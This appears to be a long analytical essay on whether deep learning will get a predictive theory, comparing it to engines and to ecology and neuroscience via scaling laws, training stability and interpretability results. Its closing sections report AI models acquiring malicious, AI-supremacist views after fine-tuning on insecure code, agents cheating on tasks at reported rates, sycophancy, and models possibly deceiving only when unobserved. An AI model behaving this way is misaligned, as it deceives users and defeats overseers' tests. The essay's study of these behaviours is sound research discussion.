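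They recommended keeping rare events in the data, since text consists largely of things that are individually rare. Zipf's law, which holds approximately in many languages, shows how this can happen. It states that a word's frequency is inversely proportional to its rank, so the tenth most common word appears a tenth as often as the most common one. If a language had 100,000 words and followed the law exactly, someone who explained only the 1,000 most common words would leave out about 38 percent of any long text, although none of the omitted words would appear more than once in about 12,000 words.

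A network trained on such text has to learn much of its irregularity to predict the next word well. In clock addition, one rule covers every example, so a short explanation is at least possible. The irregularity of text is perhaps the strongest reason to group what a language model learns with languages and economies, even though the network itself is an artifact.

In 2009, when the best language systems stored enormous tables of short phrases, Halevy and colleagues concluded that memorising was a good policy for anyone with enough examples. They were only partly right about how machines would use the data. Neural networks have since replaced those tables, and they handle long passages that appear nowhere in their training data, which they could not do if language were only a list of exceptions.

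Roberts uses a calculation to argue that learning works only because real labels follow patterns. There are 512 possible black-and-white images of nine pixels. If each can carry one of two labels, there are 2⁵¹², or about 10¹⁵⁴, ways to label them all. If every labelling were equally likely, the labels of 511 images would give no clue to the last one. A network that succeeds on new examples must therefore have found some structure in its data.

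Simon and colleagues hope that much of this structure is the same everywhere. Images, sounds and texts share certain statistical patterns, such as Zipf's law. Two different architectures for generating images, trained on the same data, can produce nearly identical pictures when they start from the same random noise. As language models improve, their internal representations become more like those of vision models, although recent work has found that this trend depends heavily on how researchers measure similarity. Simon and colleagues conclude that the field needs a theory of data as well as a theory of how networks learn from it.

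Zipf's law also shows what such a theory might leave out. Someone who knows the law can estimate how often the 5,000th most common word appears, but can't tell which word it is or what it means. Shared statistics may therefore help predict a model's loss, and perhaps the general form of its representations, but they are less likely to help predict its response to a rare phrase.

### Testing the compression argument

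Hendrycks and Hiscott argue that researchers want an explanation detailed enough to cover a huge model and short enough for a person to hold in mind, and that these demands conflict. The weights of an advanced model fill terabytes, while a paragraph takes up about a kilobyte, a billionth of a terabyte. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, engineers could presumably replace the model with something far smaller. Hendrycks and Hiscott quote Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who similarly said in a 2018 interview that if there were simple rules for spotting pedestrians in images, "it would have been a solved problem ages ago".

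Researchers can still summarise a model, but Hendrycks and Hiscott think a summary will omit edge cases, unusual situations that no simple rule handles correctly. Much of a model's complexity exists to deal with these cases, and the danger often lies in them. Hendrycks and Hiscott also quote Bob Rehder of New York University, who warns that explaining can lead people to look for general patterns and overlook exceptions.

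*The Limits of AI Explainability* (2025) turns the argument into a theorem. It measures simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given result, and proves that any explanation simpler than the model must be wrong on at least one input. This follows almost directly from the definition, because if a shorter program matched the model on every input, the model's complexity would be that shorter length.

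The theorem is correct but rules out less than it may seem to. The relevant length is that of the shortest program that gives the same answers as the network, not the size of the network's file. A network for clock addition can have thousands of weights, while a single line of code gives the same answers. Here Hendrycks and Hiscott's inference holds, since a short and complete explanation exists and the network is unnecessary. For a language model, which contains many unrelated facts, a perfect explanation would surely be enormous. But the theorem doesn't set a minimum size for the errors in a shorter explanation or determine which inputs they affect.

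How good an explanation is depends on the question, and most questions about a system do not require reproducing it. For example, no paragraph could replace a telephone directory of a million people, because the numbers follow no rule. But one sentence, "Entries are listed alphabetically by surname", is enough to explain how to find a number and to predict that Adams comes before Baker, though it does not help predict Baker's number.

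Holtzman and colleagues make a similar idea precise. They define a behaviour as a rule that takes the model's input and predicts some feature of its output, such as whether the model will get stuck repeating itself. The rule's explanatory value is the information it gives about the output:

I = H(Y) − H(Y | B)

Here Y is the output, B is the rule's prediction, and H is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. H(Y | B) is the uncertainty that remains once the prediction is known. Suppose a model replies in one of eight languages, each equally often, and the full text of a reply has an uncertainty of 1,000 bits. A rule that always predicts the language correctly removes three of those bits, since 2³ is 8. That is all of the uncertainty about the language but only 0.3 percent of the uncertainty about the text.

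Holtzman and colleagues also prefer rules that are short compared with the information they save. If the language rule takes 500 bits to write down and saves three bits per reply, it has saved more bits than it contains after 167 replies. A full copy of the model could also serve as a rule. If the model has no randomness, the copy would predict every output but wouldn't help explain any of them.

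The compression argument is therefore a weak objection to a theory of aggregate quantities, a moderate one to explaining particular mechanisms, and a stronger one to assurances about rare failures. A summary that is right about 99.9 percent of a billion replies is wrong about a million of them, and the dangerous replies may be among that million.

Even there, an explanation can be short and cover every case if it claims little enough. For example, some networks end with a function that squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1. An engineer can be certain that such a network will never output 2, whatever its weights or input. The Carnot limit also restricts every heat engine without describing any of them. But nobody can define harmful advice as simply as a number greater than 1. It is an open question whether limits of this kind can rule out the failures that people worry about,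 and the compression argument does not settle it.

### Processes with no shortcut

The physicist and software developer Stephen Wolfram has a more radical reason to expect no general theory. He calls a process computationally irreducible if the only way to learn its result is to carry out every step. The Earth's orbit is different, because an astronomer can calculate where the Earth will be in a million years without following it day by day. *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?* (Wolfram, 2024) argues that trained networks typically work by irreducible processes, so nobody should expect a "general narrative explanation" of them.

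Wolfram's evidence comes from models much simpler than neural networks. One is the cellular automaton, a row of black or white cells in which a fixed rule sets each cell's next colour from its current colour and those of its two neighbours. In one experiment, he let each position in a grid use either of two rules. To find an arrangement of rules that would make a pattern survive for exactly 50 steps, he changed the rule at one random position at a time and kept any change that did not make the result worse.

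The search succeeded, and different runs found different arrangements, most of them too complicated for anyone to see why they worked. A person can solve the problem neatly by putting one rule nearly everywhere and the other in a single well-chosen spot, but random search usually misses this solution. Wolfram compares machine learning to building a wall from whatever stones are lying around, where the only explanation for the wall's pattern is which stones were available.

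This shows that a search for something that works need not find something people can understand, but not that trained networks are generally like this. Wolfram's systems are tiny, and he trained them by random changes rather than by following a gradient. Some networks trained on clock addition learn a method that people can understand. Wolfram also infers that the processes are irreducible from how complicated they look, but doesn't prove it. One commenter on the interpretability post objected to the concept of irreducibility, arguing that predictability is a matter of degree and that calling systems reducible or irreducible hides this.

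A more technical reply accepts that irreducible processes exist. In *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, Israeli and Goldenfeld studied cellular automata that have no known shortcut. They grouped the cells into blocks, ignored some detail, and looked for a simpler rule that the blocks obeyed. They found that an irreducible automaton can be predictable, and even reducible, at this coarser level.

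One of the two rules in Wolfram's experiment, rule 146 in his numbering, provides an example that can be checked by hand. A cell turns black if it and both its neighbours are black, or if exactly one neighbour is black and the other two cells are white. Otherwise it turns white. The patterns look irregular. But if we divide the row into blocks of three cells and look only at every third step, a block is all black if and only if it and both neighbouring blocks were all black at the previous look. A row of 101 all-black blocks therefore loses one at each end every time, so we can tell without running the automaton that one will remain after 50 looks and none after 51.

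Wolfram accepts that every irreducible system contains "pockets of computational reducibility", and gives the smooth curves of training as an example, but he doubts that these pockets will coincide with what people want to know. The same example supports his doubt. When the automaton starts from random colours, only about one block in 33,000 is still full after six steps. The forecast for the blocks is perfect, but it soon amounts to predicting that almost none are full, and it leaves out the complicated patterns that the cells keep forming.

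Physicists have had better luck predicting the behavior of air. *Prediction* (2010) notes that an office contains about 10²⁵ molecules and that each molecule's path becomes unpredictable after a few collisions, yet temperature and pressure happen to be both predictable and useful. It argues that the challenge is to find the right level of description.

Nobody knows in advance whether such a level exists for a given question about a trained model. The interpretability post assumes that it usually does not, and argues that the most efficient way to predict a complex agent is to run it in its exact environment. It accepts that simplified models can make reliable predictions, but only of limited scope. For example, biologists can explain why parents in most sexually reproducing species produce about equal numbers of sons and daughters. If daughters became rare, parents who had more of them would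 have more grandchildren, and the balance would return. This prediction is precise, but it covers only one of a species' many traits.

Commenters replied that limited predictions may be the ones that matter. AlphaZero is a program that plays chess far better than people. Nobody can predict its next moves without running it, but anyone who knows roughly how it works can predict that it will win. People similarly predict one another's behavior from goals and habits, without examining the brain. A researcher might likewise be able to establish whether a model is deceptive without predicting its sentences.

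Irreducibility is also less of an obstacle for models than for ecosystems, because an engineer can run a model on a million prompts overnight, while an ecologist can't run a forest forward to see its state next year. But those runs cover only prompts someone has thought of, and the engineer can't see in advance what the model's users will do. One commenter raised a harder problem, that a test for deception works only if the model has a chance to deceive and treats the chance as real. Irreducibility therefore mainly limits predictions of behaviour in new situations, which is a reason for modest expectations more than for giving up.

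### Training and trained contents

The table sets deep learning beside the two groups. The entries for each group are generalisations with exceptions.

| Feature | Engineered artifacts | Economics, ecology and neuroscience | Deep learning | Target most affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Governing equations | Often known, sometimes only later | Mostly unknown | Known for training, but they include the data | Training dynamics |
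| Measurement | Good | Partial and noisy | Complete for anyone who has the weights | Training dynamics and mechanisms |
| Experiments | Easy to repeat | Often slow or impossible to repeat | Exactly repeatable on finished models, too costly for the largest training runs | Mechanisms |
| Origin of the parts | Designers placed them | Nobody designed them | Designers wrote the procedure, and training set the weights | Mechanisms |
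| Interactions | Few, or many that average out | Many, often local and strong | Many and weak, averaging out for the loss but not for every reply | Aggregate quantities and mechanisms |
| Behaviour | Mostly intended | Discovered | Mostly discovered | New situations |
| Irregular content | Little | A great deal, from history and human choices | A great deal, from human data | New situations |
| Short, complete explanation | Common | Rare | Possible for simple tasks, unlikely for language models | Rare failures |
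| Shortcut to running the system | Common for averages | Available for some averages | Likely for averages, unknown for most behaviour | New situations |

Training and what a model learns belong in different reference classes. Training has known equations, complete records and quantities that average well, so engineered artifacts are the better precedent for a theory of it. What a language model learns comes from human data through a process that nobody steered in detail, and people have to discover it afterwards, so neuroscience and ecology are closer precedents. Asking whether deep learning as a whole is like the steam engine or like an economy mixes a forecast about training with a forecast about what models learn, and the two can have different answers.

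Neuroscience's record is still probably too pessimistic a guide to a model's mechanisms. Much of the weak prediction in the complex-systems sciences comes from unknown equations, poor measurement and unrepeatable experiments, and a researcher who has a model's weights faces none of these problems. The remaining causes are changing conditions and people who react, which become important once a model is in use. A model's mechanisms therefore fall somewhere between engineered artifacts and the complex-systems sciences, while its behaviour among real users is closer to economics.

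The split also depends on how tightly training determines its results. If different networks trained on similar data nearly always had the same contents, as Simon and colleagues hope, theories of training and data together could predict much of what a model contains. But if small changes in the training settings lead networks to learn different methods, as they did for clock addition, researchers will have to examine the inside of each model to find out which method it learned.

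## Testing the groupings against results so far

Both groupings predict that researchers should have found some regularities in deep learning by now, so regularities alone don't favour either. Mine owners could compare engines by work per bushel of coal long before Carnot's theory of heat engines, and ecologists can fit a good model to a single lake. Their predictions differ on what comes next. If deep learning is developing like the steam engine and the airplane, theorists should be starting to derive numbers that engineers used to fit, and those numbers should hold for networks of different designs. If it is developing like economics, ecology and neuroscience, formulas should fit the data they came from but fail beyond it, incompatible explanations should fit equally well, and elaborate methods should rarely beat simple ones. Results of both kinds exist, but they are spread unevenly over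 the four targets.

### Scaling laws

The loss of a language model falls smoothly as the model and its training data grow. In 2022 a DeepMind team trained more than 400 models and fitted this formula to their losses:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited weights and data, and the team chose all the constants to match the measurements. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered about 240 of the team's data points from a published graph and obtained

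L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

For a model with a billion weights and 20 billion tokens of training data, the second and third terms are each about 0.36, and the loss is 2.53. Doubling the data multiplies the third term by 2^−0.3658, or 0.78, which lowers the loss to 2.45. Doubling the number of weights as well lowers it to 2.37 and takes four times the original computation. At a loss of 2.53, the model is as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among 12.6 equally likely tokens, compared with 10.7 at a loss of 2.37.

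The DeepMind team's own constants were wrong because its fitting program had stopped too early. They implied that a model should train on about 70 tokens per weight, while the team's other methods and the corrected constants put the best ratio near 20. The team also reported a margin of error so narrow that, by Besiroglu and colleagues' estimate, justifying it would have taken about 600,000 training runs.

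In *Skaling*, Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026) tested how well such formulas predict the loss of larger models. They fitted the standard formula to small models and used it to predict three runs with 5.8 to 10.8 billion weights, which took about ten times the computation of the largest run in their main set. The predictions were off by 5.2 percent on average. The standard formula assumes that size and data reduce the loss independently. When Videau and colleagues let the two interact, by raising the sum of their terms to a fitted power, the error fell to 0.7 percent. On a second set of models, trained by another group, the same change reduced the error only from 2.5 to 2.3 percent.

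Errors of this size are small by the standards of economics, but they are not negligible. In the worked example, 2 percent of the final loss is about 0.05, nearly a third of the improvement from doubling both weights and data.

Predictions get much worse further beyond the data. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, took four published sets of training runs and searched for constants that fit each set at least as well as those the standard procedure returns. They extended the resulting curves to 300 times the largest computation in the data. The computation needed to reach a given loss differed between the most and least optimistic curves by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on the set. Part of this spread arose because the standard procedure often misses the best fit. But on artificial data, two curves both within 1 percent of the best possible fit still differed by a factor of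 75. The curves flatten as models grow, so a small difference in loss corresponds to a large difference in computation.

Several models can fit the same data equally well, a problem that Breiman described and that the complex-systems grouping predicts. Scaling laws are dependable when extrapolated tenfold but risky when extrapolated 300-fold. A theory that supplied the exponents would remove most of the ambiguity about which model is right, because fewer constants would have to be estimated from the data.

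### Where the exponents come from

Simon and colleagues acknowledge that no framework can yet predict the exponents across realistic settings. In *Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model* (October 2026), Enoch and Dohmatob still described first-principles explanations as limited even in simple settings. They solved a toy model that predicts each word from only the previous word. Assuming that word frequencies follow Zipf's law, they derived how the model's error falls as its width grows, and the predicted curves closely matched experiments on Wikipedia articles and web text.

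*Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to predicting a scaling exponent for real language models. Its theory covers models limited by data, not by weights or computation, and requires two measurements of the text.

The first measurement is how quickly the statistical link between two tokens weakens with distance. In their data the strength of the link at distance n is roughly proportional to n^−β. (This β is a property of the text, unlike the β in the scaling law.) A model that has seen P tokens can't detect a link weaker than the random noise in its sample, which is about 1/√P. Setting n^−β equal to 1/√P gives the greatest distance at which it can learn anything useful:

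n* = P^(1/(2β))

The second measurement is how much more predictable the next token becomes with more preceding text. After n tokens, the remaining avoidable uncertainty is proportional to n^−γ. Substituting n* for n gives a predicted avoidable loss proportional to P^(−γ/(2β)).

For TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, β is 0.88 and γ is 0.325. A hundred times as much data should therefore let a model use context about 14 times as far back. The predicted exponent is 0.325/1.76, or 0.185, so the same increase in data should reduce the avoidable loss by 57 percent. For a set of Wikipedia articles, the predicted exponent is 0.141. Cagnetta and colleagues trained networks of two designs from scratch, and the measured exponents matched both predictions within uncertainty over most of the range tested.

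The researchers did not adjust any constant to match the loss curves, but they had to estimate γ from the losses of trained networks because counting every long sequence of words in a text is infeasible. The theory therefore still requires some training runs. Their models could use only a few tens of tokens of context, while commercial models train on trillions of tokens and can take in more than 100,000 at once. Nobody knows whether the theory holds at that scale.

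Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, propose that the exponents hardly depend on the text, and that the text affects only the coefficients, such as A and B in the scaling law. They trace the exponent for training time to softmax, the function that turns a language model's final numbers into probabilities. They argue that as a model learns to give one answer a probability close to 1, softmax shrinks the gradients in a way that produces an exponent of one third. They derive the same exponent for model size from separate arguments about width and depth. Besiroglu and colleagues' exponents of 0.35 and 0.37 are close to one third, but Liu and Gore present the idea as a hypothesis that needs more testing.

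If the amount of data doubles, Cagnetta and colleagues expect the avoidable loss to fall by 12 percent for the stories and 9 percent for the Wikipedia articles, while Liu and Gore expect 21 percent for any text. Both theories could be right in their own conditions, because Liu and Gore consider models that see each piece of text once, so more data also means more training steps. Training such models on texts with very different statistics would show whether the exponent changes with the text. Ecologists arguing about R² had no comparable test, so this dispute is a point in favour of the engineered-artifact grouping, even though it is unresolved.

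### The edge of stability

A short calculation gives the largest learning rate that works for a simple loss. Suppose the loss is ½ax², where x is the distance of a weight from its best value and a is the curvature, which measures how sharply the loss bends upwards. The gradient is ax, so one training step gives

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ − ηaxₜ = (1 − ηa)xₜ

Each step multiplies the distance from the best value by 1 − ηa, where a is the curvature. The distance shrinks only if this factor is between −1 and 1, which for positive a means a is less than 2/η. If the curvature is greater than that, each step overshoots the best value by more than the one before.

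The one-weight network from the start of this report, with input 2 and correct output 6, has a curvature of 8. At the learning rate of 0.05 used there, each step multiplies the difference between w and 3 by 0.6, so w moves steadily towards 3. At a learning rate of 0.3, each step multiplies it by −1.4, so w jumps from 1 to 5.8, then to −0.92, and lands further from 3 every time. The threshold between converging and diverging is a learning rate of 0.25.

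A neural network's loss curves by different amounts in different directions, and the largest of these curvatures is called the sharpness. Standard theory recommends a learning rate η small enough to keep the sharpness below 2/η. In *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) found that when they used all the training examples at every step, the sharpness instead rose to about 2/η and hovered there. A learning rate of 0.01, for example, gave a sharpness of about 200. When they cut the learning rate partway through training, raising the limit from 200 to 300, the sharpness climbed again and levelled off at the new limit. The loss jumped up and down from step to step but kept falling over longer periods.

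On a purely quadratic loss, training beyond the limit would have diverged. Theorists have since explained why it doesn't in real networks, whose loss isn't exactly quadratic. As the weights swing back and forth more widely, they also drift towards flatter regions, which lowers the sharpness again. Simon and colleagues report that equations based on this idea closely match the path of the weights in realistic networks, at least when every step uses all the examples. They add that nobody has a quantitative explanation of why the sharpness of realistic networks rises in the first place.

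Language models train on small batches of examples and use a more elaborate update rule, so the result might not have carried over. Cai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?*, tested this on models with up to 787 million weights. They paused training, replaced the real loss with a quadratic approximation, and continued with different learning rates. They first removed the effect of directions in which the loss curves downwards, because these make the approximation diverge at any learning rate. In one example the corrected approximation was stable at the actual learning rate but diverged at 1.2 times that rate, while real training continued normally. Training was close to the stability limit in most of their tests. The exceptions came when the learning rate was very low, as it often is late in training, or when the batches were small.

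The clearest success so far for the engineered-artifact grouping is a limit that can be derived in a few lines. It describes small image classifiers, and a generalised version describes language models. Researchers also know some of the conditions under which the limit stops applying, much as engineers know that circulation theory fails when a wing stalls.

### Carrying a learning rate to a larger model

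Trying many learning rates on the largest models takes too much compute, so engineers would like to find the best rate on a small model and reuse it. This fails with the usual settings because the best rate changes with the network's width (the number of neurons in each layer). *Tensor Programs V* (2022) showed that a set of scaling rules, the Maximal Update Parametrization or µP, makes the best rate nearly the same at every width.

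The main rule is to divide a layer's learning rate by its width. A neuron in a layer of width n adds up n weighted inputs, so if a training step shifts each weight by about η, and all the shifts push the output the same way, the output changes by about n × η. With a width of 1,000 and a learning rate of 0.001, the output changes by 1. With a width of 10,000, the same learning rate changes it by 10, which can destabilise training, so the rate should fall to 0.0001. *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* (2026) explains that scaling the rate this way keeps the updates in constant proportion to the weights. It also notes that the first formal proof that learning rates transfer across widths covers only simple linear networks.

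µP often works well, but perhaps not for the reasons its inventors gave. Kalra and Barkeshli (2026), in *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate*, point out that the derivation assumes a network much wider than its number of training steps, whereas real training takes many more steps than the network has neurons in a layer. In the language models they studied, µP makes four changes to the usual settings, and they tested all 16 combinations. Nearly all the benefit came from one change, a higher learning rate for the embedding layer. This layer looks up a list of numbers for each token instead of adding up inputs, so its learning rate doesn't need to shrink as the network widens. Otto's engine was a similar case, since it too worked for a different reason from the one its inventor gave.

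An empirical rule can also do better than µP. Zhou, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?*, trained models with up to 3 billion weights at various learning rates and fitted a formula for the best rate, which falls by about 22 percent when the data doubles and by about 14 percent when the model's size doubles. They then trained models with 4 and 12 billion weights on 500 billion tokens. At both sizes, the model that used the fitted rate scored higher on tests of general knowledge than the one that used µP. Zhou and colleagues also gained almost nothing from giving the embedding layer its own learning rate, which is hard to reconcile with Kalra and Barkeshli's finding. The two teams used different architectures, but nobody has shown whether that explains the disagreement.

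### Whether the theory has been useful

In April 2026, a reviewer of Simon and colleagues' paper objected that theory of this kind has had little practical use. After talking to deep learning engineers, the reviewer concluded that it had not helped them train language models and had mostly led to more theory explaining known phenomena after the fact. The reviewer accepted rules like µP as a notable exception, but added that engineers could have found them by experiment or with a toy model.

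Simon and colleagues cited scaling laws, learning-rate transfer and some new training algorithms as evidence that theory is already useful. Scaling laws are weak evidence, since engineers use exponents fitted to data rather than derived from theory. Learning-rate transfer is stronger evidence, but Zhou and colleagues' results suggest that a fitted formula may work better for large models. So the objection is largely correct for now.

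A commenter on the review suggested that if sophisticated theories of training are so hard to apply to the largest models, the missing part may be a theory of data. Cagnetta and colleagues' work supports this, because both of the quantities they measure are properties of the text. The reviewer replied that there was no reason to assume an adequate explanation existed at all, whether in the data or in the learning process.

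Deep learning theory's lack of practical use so far is only weak evidence against the engineered-artifact grouping, because thermodynamics was also slow to help engine builders. But a theory that will never be useful would also lack practical use at this stage, so the engine's history isn't evidence for the grouping either.

The evidence on training dynamics and aggregate quantities moderately favours engineered artifacts. The 2/η limit and the two exponent theories are what one would expect from a young physical science, and economics and ecology have few equivalents. The evidence would be strong if someone calculated the exponents for one of the largest models before it was trained and the prediction held.

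### Sparse autoencoders against a simple baseline

A single neuron in a language model often responds to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to interpret. Researchers try to address this with a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, which learns a large dictionary of patterns and represents each set of activations as a sum of just a few of them. They hope each pattern will correspond to one feature that people can recognise, such as text about a particular city.

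In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team published *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks*, which tested whether sparse autoencoder features help to detect harmful requests. The baseline was a linear probe, a weighted sum of the model's activations fitted to labelled examples. The probe was nearly perfect, even on kinds of request that were missing from its examples. A detector that used about 20 sparse autoencoder features did well on familiar kinds of request but distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones. The team decided to give research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

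This resembles the lake forecasts, where most models failed to beat the usual value for the date. However, the DeepMind experiment did not test whether a sparse autoencoder might find a feature that nobody was looking for. A linear probe can't do this, because it can only find what a researcher has already thought of and labelled.

### Tracing circuits

Anthropic's interpretability team had more success explaining individual answers. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial language model. They replaced parts of the model with a more interpretable substitute built from sparse features, and traced how those features influenced one another to produce an answer.

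The researchers prompted the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The traced circuit suggested that the model first activated features for Texas and then used them to arrive at Austin. If so, replacing the Texas features with California features should change the answer to Sacramento, and it did. This result meets Ayonrinde and Jaburi's third criterion for saying that a pattern represents something, which is that copying in a pattern from another input changes the output as predicted.

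The team reported that the method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then showed only a small part of what the model was doing. A quarter is impressive for a method that was then new. But the researchers themselves judged which explanations were satisfying, and an engineer who could explain only a quarter of an engine's strokes would not claim to understand the engine.

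### Explanations of random networks

Interpretability methods can also find explanations where there is nothing to explain. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo et al., 2025) takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. The standard analysis of the time found brain regions that appeared to respond to the people's emotions, because it did not correct for the chance matches that occur among so many measurements.

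Méloux and colleagues ran a similar test on a version of BERT, an older language model, with random weights. They fitted a probe to its activations on 300 sentences from film reviews. The probe distinguished positive from negative reviews better than chance, even though the network was untrained, because a random network still turns different sentences into different activations and so preserves some information about the words. Other researchers have found apparently meaningful features by applying sparse autoencoders to random networks. In an earlier study of toy models, Méloux and colleagues found several incompatible explanations for the same behaviour, even in random networks.

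Removing part of a network isn't always a conclusive test, because sometimes the part seemed essential but the behaviour stays the same as other parts compensate. Méloux and colleagues argue that the underlying problem is that the measurements often fit more than one explanation. They recommend also running every analysis on a randomised copy of the network and testing whether the trained network gives a clearly stronger result. When they did this for probes, some apparent discoveries disappeared and others became much weaker.

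These results show that a plausible explanation is poor evidence by itself. Trained networks may still have mechanisms to find, just as living brains still process emotions despite the dead salmon result. The Dallas experiment is more convincing because it correctly predicted a specific new answer, which would be unlikely if the method were only finding patterns in noise.

### Mechanisms in 2026

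In April 2026, Simon and colleagues still described mechanistic interpretability as "largely a qualitative science" that depends more on human judgement than on mathematical laws. They noted that the field had recently split into an ambitious camp, which hopes for a full scientific explanation of trained networks, and a pragmatic camp, which mostly wants interventions that work in particular cases.

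The most encouraging recent work explains why networks learn the mechanisms they do. Theorists have used simplified networks to study why training on modular addition produces representations based on angles, and why features form particular geometric arrangements when the things they represent tend to occur together in the data. An older result of this kind concerns image classifiers. By the end of training, their activations for each class gather around a single point, and these points are equally far apart. With three classes they form an equilateral triangle, and with four, a regular tetrahedron. Theorists have shown that this arrangement minimises a common form of the loss.

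These explanations cover either small tasks or the general shape of a representation. Researchers could not have used any of them to predict the Dallas circuit. They had to find it by looking inside the model, as neuroscientists had to examine the fly's neurons.

The evidence on mechanisms weakly favours the complex-systems grouping, with neuroscience as the closest match. Researchers can make real causal predictions in some cases and give partial explanations in others, but standard methods also produce false positives. The evidence is weak because the work is young and experiments on networks are much easier than experiments on brains. If researchers can explain a steadily rising share of prompts, and they test those explanations against random networks, the comparison with neuroscience will start to look too pessimistic.

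### Forecasting behaviour before testing

Developers have had some success forecasting average performance on a defined task. Before finishing GPT-4, OpenAI predicted how often the model would solve a set of programming problems, using models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's computation. *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) presented this as a success but warned that other abilities were harder to forecast. On one test of reasoning, earlier models had got worse as they grew, so extending the trend would have predicted a further decline, but GPT-4 improved.

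More recent methods predict misbehaviour. Jones and colleagues' forecasts of the riskiest query and the predictions from Shapira and colleagues' formula for sycophancy both held up reasonably well in tests. But these methods require someone to name the behaviour first, and the most worrying behaviour may be one nobody has thought to name.

*Emergent Misalignment* (2025), by Betley, Tan and colleagues, describes a case of this kind. They trained GPT-4o further on 6,000 examples of code with undisclosed security flaws. In conversations unrelated to code, the resulting model gave malicious advice and argued that AI should enslave people. On a selected set of questions it gave answers like these about 20 percent of the time, while the original model never did. No theory of training had led researchers to expect this, and a scaling law would not have predicted it.

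Researchers soon found ways to anticipate some effects of this kind. In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Chen, Arditi and colleagues identified directions in a model's activations that correspond to traits such as malice, sycophancy and a tendency to make things up. They measured how far a set of training examples pointed along each direction. This measure predicted, before training, which traits the model would acquire from those examples. The result is promising because it connects the data, an internal mechanism and later behaviour. But it came after such effects had already surprised researchers, it used fairly small models, and it covers only traits for which researchers have already found a direction.

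People still discover most model behaviour by running the model. In early December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its own safety tests that includes how often AI agents cheat on tasks. The rates below come from 25 scenarios.

| Model | Developer | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
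| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The highest rate is nearly 80 times the lowest, and two models from the same company differ by a factor of almost eight. If cheating followed from something general about how networks learn, the rates should be closer together, or at least change smoothly with a model's size or loss. The differences more likely reflect choices each developer made in training, and developers publish few of the details. An outside forecaster could have guessed that some models would cheat more than others, but could have found these rates only by running the tests.

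The evidence on behaviour in new situations therefore favours the complex-systems grouping fairly strongly. Forecasts work for familiar tasks and for behaviour already defined, but they miss changes like those Betley and colleagues found. The case would be weaker if forecasters could regularly predict results like Gray Swan's from a model's training data and settings.

### Rare failures

Tests can measure a failure that happens in 1 percent of runs, but they are slow to rule out rarer ones. If a model fails with probability p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ, which drops to 5 percent when n is about 3/p. A tester who wants to be 95 percent confident that failures occur in fewer than one run in a thousand therefore needs about 3,000 runs without a failure, and for one in a billion, about 3 billion. The result applies only to conditions like those of the test.

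No theory of training or mechanism currently offers a shortcut to assurance about rare failures. Jones and colleagues' method reduces the number of runs needed, but its errors are too large for a guarantee. Early engineered artifacts lacked this assurance too. Boilers, for example, kept exploding for decades after Clausius's paper. Both groupings predict that such assurance would be missing at this stage, so its absence barely helps in choosing between them.

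## Combining the classes into a forecast

Theorists of training have produced results like those of a young physical science, but people still discover most of a model's behaviour by running it. It is better to take a base rate from each class and weight it by how well that class fits the outcome in question, because a forecaster who chose one class for all of deep learning would have to ignore one of these findings.

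### Consulting several classes

The forecaster David Manheim argues for this in *Multitudinous outside views*. His main example is a six-month forecast of Tesla's share price, made when the shares cost $1,800. For 90 percent of the previous year they had cost between $200 and $1,000, so Tesla's own recent prices were a poor guide. The prices of all shares, or of all car makers' shares, would have been even worse. Other shares that had risen ninefold in a year were few and had little in common with Tesla, though they might seem a closer match.

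Manheim then looks for a reference class to help predict how long Kim Jong-un, the leader of North Korea, will live. Men there live to 68 on average. Kim's brother died at 46, his father at 70 and his grandfather at 82. Kim is also the dictator of a small nuclear power who knows that Muammar Gaddafi of Libya died violently after giving up his nuclear programme. This last description fits Kim best, but he is the only member of that class.

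Each of these classes comes from a model of what matters. A demographer classifies Kim by age and country, and a political scientist by how he holds power. Manheim recommends consulting several experts because each knows something useful.

Some of Manheim's readers asked how much weight to give each class. Manheim replied that weights were better than nothing, but that a causal model helps more. For example, if a share's price moves at random from day to day, the forecaster mainly needs to know how widely such shares fluctuate, and the exact choice of class matters less. For deep learning, the causal question is what allows a predictive theory to emerge. If the main requirements are known equations and quantities that average out, someone forecasting a theory of training loss should count gases and weather alongside engines, even though only engines are engineered.

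### Reference class tennis

People who argue only from precedent can go on indefinitely. One cites the steam engine, another answers with ecology, the first replies with weather forecasting, and neither learns anything new about neural networks. Forecasters call this "reference class tennis", and it often ends with both people keeping the class they started with.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, thinks reference classes work well only when the forecaster has about a dozen past cases and the new case differs from them no more than they differ from one another. Christmas shopping meets this condition because this year's shopping differs from last year's about as much as last year's did from the year before. He argues that for events 20 years away, picking one class out of a hundred candidates amounts to assuming the conclusion.

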